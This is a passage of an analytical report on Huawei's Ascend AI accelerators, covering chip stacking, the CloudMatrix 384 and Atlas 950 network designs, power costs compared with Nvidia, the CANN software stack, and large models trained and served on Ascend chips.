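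The 960PR could challenge the forecast. Its FP4 performance is double what people had expected, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026). If the expectation was 4 PFLOPS, the chip would reach 8 PFLOPS in the third quarter of 2027, less than three years after the B200. Huawei might achieve this by adding FP4 hardware, as Nvidia did with the B300, in which case FP8 and FP16 performance would not see the same gain. Huawei's planned 4,096-chip Ascend 960 system would deliver 16 exaFLOPS in FP4, or 3.9 PFLOPS per chip, but it may use the 960DT rather than the 960PR.

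The new dates do affect another of Epoch AI's figures, its projection that Nvidia's lead in FP4 will reach about 17.5 times in 2027. That matches Rubin's 35 PFLOPS divided by the 950's 2. Once the 960DT is available, Rubin's lead falls to 8.75 times, which is half of what Epoch AI projected but still larger than the B300's lead over the 950DT.

Huawei will need much more silicon per package to meet these targets, because the 960 will probably stay on the 950's process and the 970's N+4 process is only about 20% denser. If the chip design and clock speed stay the same, the 960 would need 1,600 mm² of compute silicon, the area of four 950 dies, to double the 950's arithmetic throughput. The 970 would need about 2,700 mm² to meet its target. Better chip designs could reduce these areas. Larger packages are also harder to assemble, and each failure costs more.

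Nvidia is also enlarging its packages. TSMC plans to offer packages 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 and 14 times in 2028, and Nvidia can fill them with denser silicon.

### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which divides a processor's circuits between two or more stacked layers of silicon. Each layer still has 5 nm- or 7 nm-class transistors, but two layers can fit twice as many in the same package area. Some signals also travel a shorter distance because they can cross between layers instead of running across a large die.

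Splitting a processor block across two layers requires very dense connections between them. The solder bumps in HBM are too large and far apart for this, so LogicFolding uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on one layer directly to pads on the other.

Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first. It reports that its folded 2026 Kirin processor has 54% more transistors per unit of area, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed. The density figures are best used to compare Huawei's own chips with each other, because Huawei gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 Kirin, while Ahmad and Wagner calculated 113 million for N+3.

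Much of the power saving appears to come from a lower voltage. TrendForce reports that Huawei reduced the core voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so this alone would cut it by about 33%. Folding may have made the lower voltage possible, because signals take less time to travel along shorter wires. According to Newsgd, Huawei also claims that the whole phone performs 42% better, but that depends on software and other parts too.

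The Ascend 990, due around 2030, is the first accelerator on Huawei's roadmap with LogicFolding. Accelerators are harder to fold than phone chips because large dies have lower yields. If 70% of phone dies work, as in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-die stacks do. At the same defect density, only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would work, or about 12% with dies the size of the 950's. Huawei could avoid most of these losses by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, but bonding can also damage dies.

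Heat is another obstacle to stacking, because each layer makes the other harder to cool. The problem is greater for an accelerator, which uses hundreds of watts, than for a phone processor, which uses perhaps 10.

Stacking can also make the memory bottleneck worse. Connections to HBM run through the edges of the compute die. Doubling a die's width and height gives four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge length for connections. A second layer of logic adds arithmetic without adding edge length. Huawei therefore also wants to bond memory directly above or below the logic, where connections can cover the whole surface.

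Export controls restrict LogicFolding less than they restrict finer printing. Epoch AI lists the main hybrid-bonding machines as uncontrolled, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in flash storage. But YMTC's chips run cooler than processors and tolerate defects better.

Nvidia will probably use stacked logic before Huawei's Ascend line does. Its Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly have stacked dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers together would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times as many as a single layer of SMIC's N+4.

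## Linking many Ascends into one system, and the power it takes

CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, performs about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. It uses more than five times as many chips and about four times as much power.

### Why weaker chips need a larger network

A large language model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many, which must exchange intermediate results for every token. The chips joined by a system's fastest network form its scale-up domain, and traffic leaving the domain uses a slower network. Nvidia's GB300 rack has 72 chips, each of which can send 900 GB/s to the others but only 100 GB/s beyond the rack, according to Epoch AI.

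A 910C has about a third of a Blackwell's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so matching one rack of 72 Blackwells takes about 230 of them. If Huawei's fast network also stopped at 72 chips, the same job would have to be split across four of these networks, and the slow links between them would slow it down.

Nvidia also announced a larger domain in 2022, called Ranger, which linked 256 H100s, but never put it into production. According to SemiAnalysis, the many optical parts and second layer of switches made Ranger too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted the same drawbacks because it had no stronger chip.

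### Inside CloudMatrix 384

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Huawei employees, describes a system that fills 16 racks, 12 for computing and four for switches. Each computing rack has four nodes, and each node has eight 910Cs, four CPUs and seven switch chips.

The links out of each node can carry everything its eight 910C chips send. Each chip has 14 links to the network, which together carry about 392 GB/s in each direction, or 28 GB/s per link, so the eight chips can send 3,136 GB/s. The node's seven switch chips each have 16 links to the switch racks. At 28 GB/s per link, these 112 links also carry 3,136 GB/s.

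The switch racks contain 112 more switch chips. Each has 48 ports, one for every node, so data can go between any two nodes through a single chip in these racks. The network is non-blocking, meaning that any two Ascends can exchange data at the full rate of about 0.4 TB/s each way even while all the others are busy, unless several send to the same one. Zuo and colleagues report that sending data between nodes rather than within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

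The links between racks are optical, because copper cables can connect at most two racks at these speeds. SemiAnalysis counts 6,912 optical transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals to light and back. The fast network uses 14 per chip, or 5,376 in total. The other 1,536 presumably serve a second, slower network that connects one CloudMatrix to another. A third network uses ordinary Ethernet for storage and management.

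Epoch AI says Huawei uses copper within each rack, while SemiAnalysis says the system has no copper cables. Both may be right if Epoch AI means the wiring on circuit boards. In the layout Zuo and colleagues describe, even nodes in the same rack communicate through the switch racks.

### Against Nvidia's 72-chip rack

The ratios for arithmetic, memory and power in the next table come from SemiAnalysis' April 2025 comparison, and the Nvidia rack's arithmetic rate comes from TechRadar's *No Nvidia?*. The power figure for CloudMatrix is less certain because it comes from a repost on the developer site BestHub, which attributes it to SemiAnalysis. The remaining totals follow from these ratios and each chip's specifications. BF16 is a 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as FP16 on both chips.

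| Measure | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | System ratio | Ratio per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 | – |
| BF16 arithmetic (PFLOPS) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 | 0.31 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 | 0.68 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,230 | 580 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Fast network, total each way (TB/s) | 150 | 65 | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| Power (kW) | About 500 | About 120 | 4.1 | 0.77 |

Huawei's system has the higher total in every row, although each Ascend has less of everything than a Blackwell. CloudMatrix needs 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's system per unit of arithmetic, 1.9 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.2 times as much per unit of memory capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports a gap of 2.3 times in arithmetic per watt from the same analysis, while SemiAnalysis' subtitle gives 2.6. The figures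 may differ because SemiAnalysis revised its power estimate.

One CloudMatrix uses enough power to run four GB200 racks, which could together deliver 720 PFLOPS. Even two of those racks would perform more operations per second than CloudMatrix at half the power, but they would have little more than half its memory and a much slower connection between them. CloudMatrix's advantage is therefore greatest for models that need a lot of memory in one fast network.

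The comparison also depends on the number format. Blackwell runs twice as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit formats, which would bring the Nvidia rack to about 360 PFLOPS. The 910C has no FP8 hardware, so CloudMatrix would fall behind if it were limited to 16-bit numbers. It can use 8-bit integers instead, and the efficiency figures that Zuo and colleagues report imply a peak of about 1,500 trillion integer operations per second for each 910C. For models that keep their accuracy in that format, Huawei would regain its lead of about 1.6 times.

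### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much larger and joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. Xu announced it in September 2025 for release in the fourth quarter of 2026. Its 128 computing cabinets and 32 network cabinets take up 1,000 square metres. Huawei's target is 8 exaFLOPS (8,000 PFLOPS) in FP8.

Xu said the SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's coming Rubin rack and 6.7 times as much computing power. The chip comparison counts each Rubin package as two chips because Nvidia counted its two dies separately at the time. If each package counts as one chip, the SuperPoD would have 114 times as many, and one Rubin would have the computing power of about 17 Ascend 950DT chips. Seven Rubin racks would have more FP8 computing power than the SuperPoD's 160 cabinets.

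The CloudMatrix design does not scale to 8,192 chips because all 48 ports on each chip in its switch racks are already in use. A larger non-blocking network would need bigger switches or another full layer of them, with more optical links. Huawei instead built a hierarchy. According to Epoch AI, each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a block of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight blocks. Neighbouring chips have the fastest connections, while distant ones share links that can become congested.

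Huawei advertises 2 TB/s of network bandwidth per chip, which probably counts both directions, so each chip can send 1 TB/s. This is injection bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Xu's total of 16.3 petabytes per second for the whole SuperPoD is roughly 8,192 times 2 TB/s, so it doesn't guarantee that rate between distant chips either.

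A more useful measure is bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of a system can send data to the other half. Nvidia's rack has enough for all 72 chips to send at full speed. According to Epoch AI, Huawei publishes neither this figure for the SuperPoD nor the bandwidth between particular pairs of chips.

The missing figure could matter a lot. If every chip sends data evenly to all the others, seven-eighths of the traffic has to leave the sender's block. With that traffic, if the top layer could carry, for example, a quarter of what the chips can inject, each chip could send only about 0.29 TB/s in total, less than in CloudMatrix.

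### Which work suits a layered network

Mixture-of-experts models run fairly well despite the hierarchy. These models divide some layers into many "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each such layer and sends each token to eight. Zuo and colleagues spread the model over 320 dies in CloudMatrix, with one expert per die, so that no die had to read the weights of several experts in turn. This arrangement combines the memory bandwidth of many weak chips.

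Those 320 dies come in 160 packages, which fit in one 1,024-chip block. A full SuperPoD could run about 50 such groups, and little traffic would reach the top layer if the software kept each group inside a block. But a customer using the system this way gains little from having all 8,192 chips in one network.

Small messages may also help. Epoch AI cites a Huawei figure that 96% of the messages in this kind of work are two bytes long, so the network's delay matters more than its bandwidth. But a token's data takes up thousands of bytes, so most of these messages are probably control signals, and the remaining 4% could still contain most of the data.

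Tensor parallelism is harder to spread across racks because it splits individual matrix calculations among several chips, which have to combine their partial results before the model can continue. Engineers would want to keep it within a 64-chip rack. During training, the upper layers of the network can carry traffic from data and pipeline parallelism, which send much less data between groups of chips than tensor parallelism does. In data parallelism, each group trains its own copy of the model and periodically shares its updates. In pipeline parallelism, each group handles different layers of one model.

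Google has shown that a large system can work without equal connections between all its chips. It links 9,216 of its TPU accelerators in a three-dimensional grid, so performance depends partly on which chips are next to each other. Huawei's software would have to be just as careful about which chips it assigns work to.

Huawei's Xu expected the SuperPoD, with 21 times as many chips as the Atlas 900 A3 (the hardware behind CloudMatrix), to train 17 times as fast. Each 950DT would therefore train about 20% more slowly than a 910C. The network or the 950DT's lower FP16 speed could be responsible. For inference, Xu projected a gain of 26.5 times. This almost exactly matches the increase in total memory bandwidth, so Huawei may have calculated it from specifications.

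### What Huawei has delivered

Huawei first publicly showed a physical Atlas 950 in July 2026. *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* (李, 2026) reports that the machine linked 1,024 chips. In September Huawei said Ascend 950 systems had entered commercial use. According to TechNode, the version offered through Huawei Cloud also has 1,024 chips. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that the overseas service opened on schedule. An unsigned summary of broker research on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN reports that China Telecom has installed Ascend 950 systems in a pool of roughly 10,000 chips.

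None of these reports describes an installed system with 8,192 chips in one domain. The 1,024-chip version is a single block, so it avoids the top layer, where congestion is most likely. Its success would therefore be weak evidence of how well the full SuperPoD would work.

There is little independent evidence on how well linked Ascends perform. SemiAnalysis' October 2026 tests of the 950PR covered one package, not the network between packages. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's engineering could narrow the gap with Nvidia, but does not consider the results from production use strong enough to assume that this engineering fully offsets the chips' weakness.

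### Optics, failures and floor space

Huawei's plans for the Ascend 960 indicate how much power optical links use. Its new 4,096-chip system replaces 40,000 optical modules with 5,500 units called Hi-ONE, which convert signals to light close to the processors. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the change saves more than 550 kW. The saving is about 134 W per Ascend, and the total is more than an entire CloudMatrix uses.

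The saving is also about 14 W for each of the old 800-gigabit-per-second modules. If CloudMatrix's 400-gigabit transceivers use half as much, its 6,912 transceivers draw about 48 kW, a tenth of the system's power. Nvidia avoids most of this power use by using copper inside its rack. Huawei partly does the same with the Atlas 950, which has twice as many chips per rack as CloudMatrix and connects them electrically, according to 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*.

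A system with more parts also fails more often. 陶 cites Meta's training of its Llama 3.1 model, which stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on about 16,000 Nvidia chips. At that rate, a job on 72 chips would stop about once a month, one on 384 chips every five days and one on 8,192 chips every six hours. Each stop wastes the work done since the last saved copy, plus the time it takes to restart. Even if Ascends were as reliable as the Nvidia chips, a job that needed three times as many of them would stop three times as often.

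Xu said Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable, partly by detecting a fault and switching to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. That would prevent many network interruptions but would not help when an Ascend or its memory fails. Huawei claims 99.8% availability for the 4,096-chip system, or about 18 hours of downtime a year.

Floor space is a smaller problem. CloudMatrix takes up 16 racks to Nvidia's one, so it does about a tenth as much arithmetic per rack. Spreading the chips out makes each rack easier to cool, but the buyer needs a larger building and longer cables.

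### Can China afford the electricity?

SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that China was short of chips but not of electricity, so Huawei could sensibly accept lower power efficiency to build larger systems. It said China had added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has.

At Huawei's current output, China adds more than enough generating capacity each year to power the new Ascends. CloudMatrix uses about 1.3 kW per Ascend, including the other processors, switches and optics. At that rate, the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need about 2 GW. China has added an average of at least 70 GW of capacity a year. Solar and wind plants produce only part of the time, but even if the new capacity averaged a quarter of its maximum output, each year's additions would supply an average of about 18 GW, nine times what the Ascends need.

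Electricity could become a constraint if chip production grew several times over. At the same rate, ten million Ascends a year would need 13 GW. That is most of that 18 GW, and factories and households need new power too. A data centre also needs a grid connection in the right place. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. If each used as much power as a chip in CloudMatrix, the site would need about 210 MW.

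CloudMatrix uses roughly 300 kW more than GB200 racks with the same arithmetic performance, which would need about 200 kW. Over a year of continuous use, the difference comes to 2.6 million kilowatt-hours. The next table shows the cost of that electricity at three assumed prices, excluding cooling. It compares five years of the extra electricity with the cost of the 384 chips, which is $5.8 million based on Morgan Stanley's figure of about $15,000 each.

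| Price per kWh | Extra cost per year | Five-year extra cost as a share of chip price |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $130,000 | 11% |
| $0.08 | $210,000 | 18% |
| $0.12 | $320,000 | 27% |

The extra electricity is therefore noticeable but affordable, even at the highest of these prices. Cheap power alone would not make the two systems equally cheap to run, because CloudMatrix uses 2.5 times as much electricity per unit of arithmetic as a GB200 rack. Its owner would have to pay 60% less per kilowatt-hour to get the same bill for the same work.

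Chinese buyers have to compare the Ascend with an H200 at about $110,000, not with a GB200. All the electricity for one Ascend in a CloudMatrix would cost about $5,700 over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so chip price and availability matter far more to these buyers than efficiency.

Ample power does nothing to increase the supply of compute dies or memory, though.

Huawei's customers abroad would also have to run the systems on their own countries' power. One alternative is to keep the chips in China and sell their computing output abroad. According to ServerNews, the 950DT cluster for foreign customers works this way and is located in a city on China's southern coast.

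## Software, and the models trained and served on Ascend

An Ascend approaches its peak speed only when software keeps its cores supplied with work. Huawei's software for this is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), first released in 2018. By 2026 CANN could run a new DeepSeek model on the day it came out, and several Chinese developers had trained large models on Ascends. But Chinese labs still use Nvidia chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI.

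### From a model to the chip

Developers usually write a model in PyTorch, a framework that represents it as a sequence of operations such as matrix multiplication. The chip carries out each operation with a kernel, a small program written for that type of chip. An adapter passes PyTorch's operations to Huawei's CANN software, which has three main layers. The library layer contains ready-made kernels and the routines that chips use to exchange data. The runtime reserves memory and starts the kernels in the right order, and the driver sends the commands to the hardware.

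CANN also includes a compiler called the graph engine, which works on the whole sequence of operations at once. It can merge neighbouring operations into one kernel, so the chip doesn't have to write an intermediate result to main memory and read it back. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, compare this design to CUDA's and say developers can move to it with minimal code changes.

### Why CUDA code does not carry over

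That description is fair for a model built from standard PyTorch operations, because CANN already has kernels for them. But leading labs also write their own kernels, often in CUDA, to speed up the slowest parts of a model. A CUDA kernel compiles into instructions that only Nvidia chips can run, so engineers have to write a new version for the Ascend.

The new version often needs a different structure. CUDA uses the SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads) programming model. The programmer writes the steps for one thread, which may handle a single number, and the chip runs thousands of threads at once. Each thread can read from its own address in memory. Ascend chips before the 950 used SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction processes a row of numbers. The programmer has to arrange the data into rows and plan when to copy each block into the core's small local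 memory. SIMD uses silicon efficiently, but Epoch AI describes it as hard to program.

The 950 supports both SIMD and SIMT. Engineers can keep SIMD for regular arithmetic and use SIMT for work that accesses scattered memory addresses, such as collecting all the tokens meant for one expert. SIMT lets them reuse more of a CUDA kernel's logic, but they still have to recompile the kernel with Huawei's tools, replace any calls to Nvidia's libraries and tune it for a chip with separate cube and vector cores.

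### Measuring a training run

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic throughput used for calculations the model needs. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to run the model forwards and four to work out how to adjust it. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 600 billion operations per token. If 1,000 chips train it at 200,000 tokens a second, they do 120 PFLOPS of useful work. If each chip has a peak of 400 TFLOPS, the total peak is 400 PFLOPS and the MFU is 30%. The other 70% is lost to waiting for data or other chips, and to repeated calculations.

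Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures a chip's useful throughput only against its own peak. An Ascend 910B at 50% MFU delivers about 200 TFLOPS of useful throughput, while an H100 at 40% delivers about 400.

### Large models trained on Ascends

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describe training runs by Huawei's Pangu team. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from the state-owned carrier China Telecom, describes the best-documented run by another developer. Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, gives that model's total size. The food-delivery company Meituan built the largest model in the table, LongCat-2.0, without Nvidia hardware. Udinmwen (2026), in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*, reports that Meituan used Huawei's chips.

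| Model | Published | Total parameters | Active per token | Ascends used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 135 billion | 135 billion | 8,192 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | 718 billion | 39 billion | About 6,000 |
| LongCat-2.0 | July 2026 | 1.6 trillion | – | – |
| Xing4 | November 2026 | 285 billion | 17 billion | 8,192 (910C) |

Pangu Ultra is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with an MFU of over 52%. Much of the work went into reducing idle time. The engineers divided the model's layers among eight groups of chips, each of which waits for results from the one before. With 16 batches of data, each group would have been idle for 7 / (7 + 16) = 30% of the time. Giving each group six smaller sets of layers instead of one large block cut the idle share to 7 / (7 + 96) = 7% and raised the MFU to 43%.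 Most of the remaining gain came from merged kernels, some of which send data while they calculate.

The whole run took about 10²⁵ operations. If the chips were 910Bs with a peak of 400 TFLOPS, as their 64 GB of memory suggests, it lasted about 75 days at 50% utilisation. About 4,100 H100s at 40% utilisation would have finished in the same time. Huawei also reports that the training loss, a measure of the model's errors, had none of the sudden jumps common in large runs. The finished model scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and coding tests.

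Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently because tokens must travel between chips to reach their experts, and some experts receive more work than others. Huawei's first setup for training Pangu Ultra MoE reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 18.9% on about 4,000 Ascend chips. The final setup reached 30% on about 6,000 chips and processed 1.46 million tokens a second, 60% more per chip than the first.

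The 30% figure may be too high. Each chip did about 57 TFLOPS of useful work by the rule of six operations per parameter, or 14% of a 400 TFLOPS peak. The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, and Huawei sold slower versions of the 910B. Together these could explain most of the difference between 14% and 30%.

Huawei also chose the shape of this model to suit the chip, which a lab moving an existing model to Ascends cannot do. Its engineers simulated about 10,000 designs on the 910B and picked one with relatively few, wide layers, because the Ascend has a lot of arithmetic capacity relative to its memory and network bandwidth. In the simulation, the chosen 61-layer design trained nearly 15% faster than one with 66 layers.

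Xing4 is stronger evidence that outsiders can train on Ascends, although China Telecom relied on Huawei's software throughout, including the MindSpore framework instead of PyTorch. Xing4 needs only an eighth as much arithmetic per token as Pangu Ultra, so its training run was probably much smaller than the 8,192 chips suggest. At an assumed MFU of 20%, those chips could process 10 trillion tokens in about nine days.

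### DeepSeek's failed run and what followed

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends in 2025. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI cites the failure as a sign of weak software, but unreliable chips or network links could also stop a run. Huawei published its Pangu results the same year, so Ascends could train large models when Huawei ran the training itself.

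Training requires more of the software than serving does. It needs extra kernels to update the model's weights, and thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks. A small numerical error can build up and spoil the result. In serving, users can be moved to another server if one fails.

In June 2026 Chinese chips were already common for running finished models, but *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that none of China's top models was known to have been pretrained on them. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. LongCat-2.0, released three weeks after Shen's survey, may be the first exception, depending on which models count as top. The survey of models that use Chinese chips also covers GLM-Image, an image generator from the Beijing company Zhipu.

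Some labs have moved only the later stages of training to Ascend. According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train all the parameters of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 26 TB for this model, and 1,000 910Cs have 128 TB. The result therefore shows that the software can divide a very large model among many chips, but post-training takes far less computing than pretraining. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

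DeepSeek did not disclose which chips it used to train V4. Huawei said its chips did part of the training for V4-Flash, the smaller version, according to *Part 2*, a newsletter article on what V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia.

### Serving DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix

Zuo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the 384 Ascends in a CloudMatrix, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. The decode results depend heavily on how long each user can wait for a token. The table is for prompts of 4,096 tokens.

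| Limit per token | Simultaneous users per chip | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 96 | 1,943 | 20 |
| 30 milliseconds | 24 | 974 | 41 |
| 15 milliseconds | 8 | 538 | 67 |

Generating tokens about three times as fast for each user cuts the chip's total output by 72%, because each read of the weights then serves fewer users.

In this comparison, the 910C reached about 90% of the H100's rate in both prefill and decode, well above the 60% that DeepSeek's research reportedly found. Running SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, an H100 processed 6,288 tokens a second in prefill and produced 2,172 a second in decode, at about 56 milliseconds per token. The 910C's measured prefill rate was 5,655 tokens a second. The paper's abstract gives a higher rate of 6,688, which is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load on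 the experts.

Part of the 910C's good result comes from using 8-bit integers in place of FP8. The conversion lost little accuracy. On each of 16 tests, the converted R1 either beat DeepSeek's own service or scored within one percentage point of it. The fast network also helped by reducing the time the Ascends spent waiting for data. As a result, overlapping communication with arithmetic raised decode output by only 6% to 9% on CloudMatrix, compared with a reported 35% on H100s.

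The comparison is imperfect because Huawei tuned its software for this model and took the Nvidia results from other people's tests. Both decode results also assume that the model correctly guesses an extra token 70% of the time. DeepSeek's own H800s averaged 1,850 tokens a second in decode, but they were serving real users, whose requests are less regular than those in a test.

Nvidia's results can also change quickly with better software. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. The 90% figure is therefore best read as a comparison of two software setups in mid-2025.

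### DeepSeek V4 on launch day

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* lists a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters and a Flash version with 284 billion. Within hours, Huawei said in a livestream that CANN supported V4 on the 950PR and 950DT, Chow and Chen reported. According to TrendForce, older Ascend systems and chips from several other Chinese companies also supported it.

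Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN were the only software platforms with optimised support for DeepSeek V4 on the day it was released. On AMD's MI355X, by contrast, each user got only one or two tokens a second that day. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only CUDA had optimised support. DeepSeek also served part of its V4 traffic on Huawei chips from the start.

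Huawei had an advantage, however, because DeepSeek gave Chinese companies early access to V4 but did not let American chipmakers prepare for it, according to *Part 2*. AMD's engineers raised their chip's output more than a hundredfold in under a month, mostly by writing proper kernels to replace slow general-purpose code. Their poor first result may therefore have been due as much to a lack of preparation time as to AMD's software. Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, produced corrupted output for more than a week under its default settings, but two open-source programs, SGLang and vLLM, ran V4 well on Nvidia chips immediately.

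Shan and colleagues also examined a recording of V4-Flash running on the 950DT, which shows how CANN keeps the chip busy. CANN runs independent parts of the model at the same time and divides the cube and vector cores among them. A small general-purpose processor on the Ascend plans the irregular parts of attention, so the chip doesn't wait for the server's main processor. Some kernels combine arithmetic with sending tokens to experts.

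The recording does not show how an Ascend chip compares with an Nvidia chip. In June, Shan and colleagues said they had Huawei performance figures and planned to compare them with H200 and B200 results from the same test.

Another newsletter article, *DeepSeek V4*, reports 4,700 tokens a second per Ascend 950 for V4-Pro, with a latency of 20 milliseconds and prompts of 8,000 tokens. That is more than twice the 1,943 tokens a second that the 910C reached with R1, despite longer prompts and a much lower latency. But the models differ, and the 20 milliseconds may be the time for each decode step rather than each token. Huawei's published V4 benchmarks time decode steps, each of which can produce several tokens.

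Chip supply may have limited this service more than software did. According to *The Co-Design*, DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro to a quarter of its original level and said it would cut the price further once Ascend 950 systems shipped.

### DeepSeek's libraries for Ascend

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend support for six software projects, five of them its own. These are the tools its engineers use to get more speed out of a chip than standard kernels provide:

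- TileLang, the one project that is not DeepSeek's own, is an open-source language for writing kernels. Programmers describe what should happen to blocks of a matrix, and a compiler works out many of the details for a particular chip.
- DeepGEMM multiplies matrices.
- FlashMLA calculates attention.
- DeepEP sends tokens to the chips that hold their experts and brings back the results.
- TileKernels and DeepSelect provide further kernels.

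Ascend versions of these tools mean that other developers who use DeepSeek's designs no longer have to write the hardest kernels themselves. TileLang could matter most in the long run because engineers can use it to write new kernels for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, though they may still need to tune each version separately.

DeepSeek had already tried one technique on both kinds of chip while developing V4. The technique divides the experts into groups, so that the chip can calculate with one group while tokens for another are still arriving. According to *DeepSeek V4*, this made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast on both platforms. This shows that the technique helps both by a similar amount, but the article wrongly takes it as proof that the two perform equally.

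Shan and Patel describe the collaboration as a trade. Huawei has its Pangu models but no leading AI lab to show what its chips can do, while DeepSeek has leading models but cannot buy enough computing power. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. Their October article also analyses how DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash model runs.

In 2025 Huawei began publishing CANN's source code, which lets outside developers fix or change the lower layers. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, quote a Huawei engineer as saying that the company contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM. The engineer was speaking at an event held by MiniMax, a Chinese AI company whose models also run on Ascends.

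### How mature is CANN?

Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed", but Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA. They disagree partly because Shan and Patel studied DeepSeek models that Huawei and DeepSeek engineers had spent months adapting to the Ascend, while Epoch AI considers the full range of work that developers do on Nvidia chips, including training.

Shan and Patel have the better case on serving DeepSeek's models. CANN supported V4 on the day the model was released, and DeepSeek used it to serve paying customers. Epoch AI's main example of failure, the R2 run, dates from 2025. Its analysis also uses the Ascend schedule from before September 2026, so it may not account for DeepSeek's new libraries.

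Epoch AI's view fits the evidence better for training and for developers without Huawei's help. Huawei or a state-owned company ran each of the best-documented training projects. A small lab with an unusual model may find that CANN lacks a kernel it needs, and it can't expect Huawei to send engineers. CUDA has had many more users to find such gaps.

The gap could narrow quickly if more labs have to use Ascends. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia improved CUDA by fixing problems that leading AI companies found, and that Chinese labs could find problems for Huawei to fix in the same way. They might be more willing to share details of their models, since many already publish them. DeepSeek's September release is an early example of this.

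DeepSeek may soon provide a better test of training on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper, STAR Market Daily, which attributed the plan to several industry sources. If DeepSeek pretrains V5 on Ascends from start to finish, which it could not do with R2, the model FLOPs utilization (MFU) and the number of interruptions would show how much of the chips' peak performance a leading lab can use.

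## How much Nvidia compute the whole Ascend output replaces

The Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would together match the peak arithmetic speed of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is just under 4% of Nvidia's own output for the year, which is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. By one count, however, Ascends made up almost two-fifths of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025.

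### The sum for 2026

For this calculation, Epoch AI compares the Ascend 950 with the H100 in FP8 and the 910C with the H100 in FP16. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for memory bandwidth, with the H100's 3.35 TB/s as one unit.

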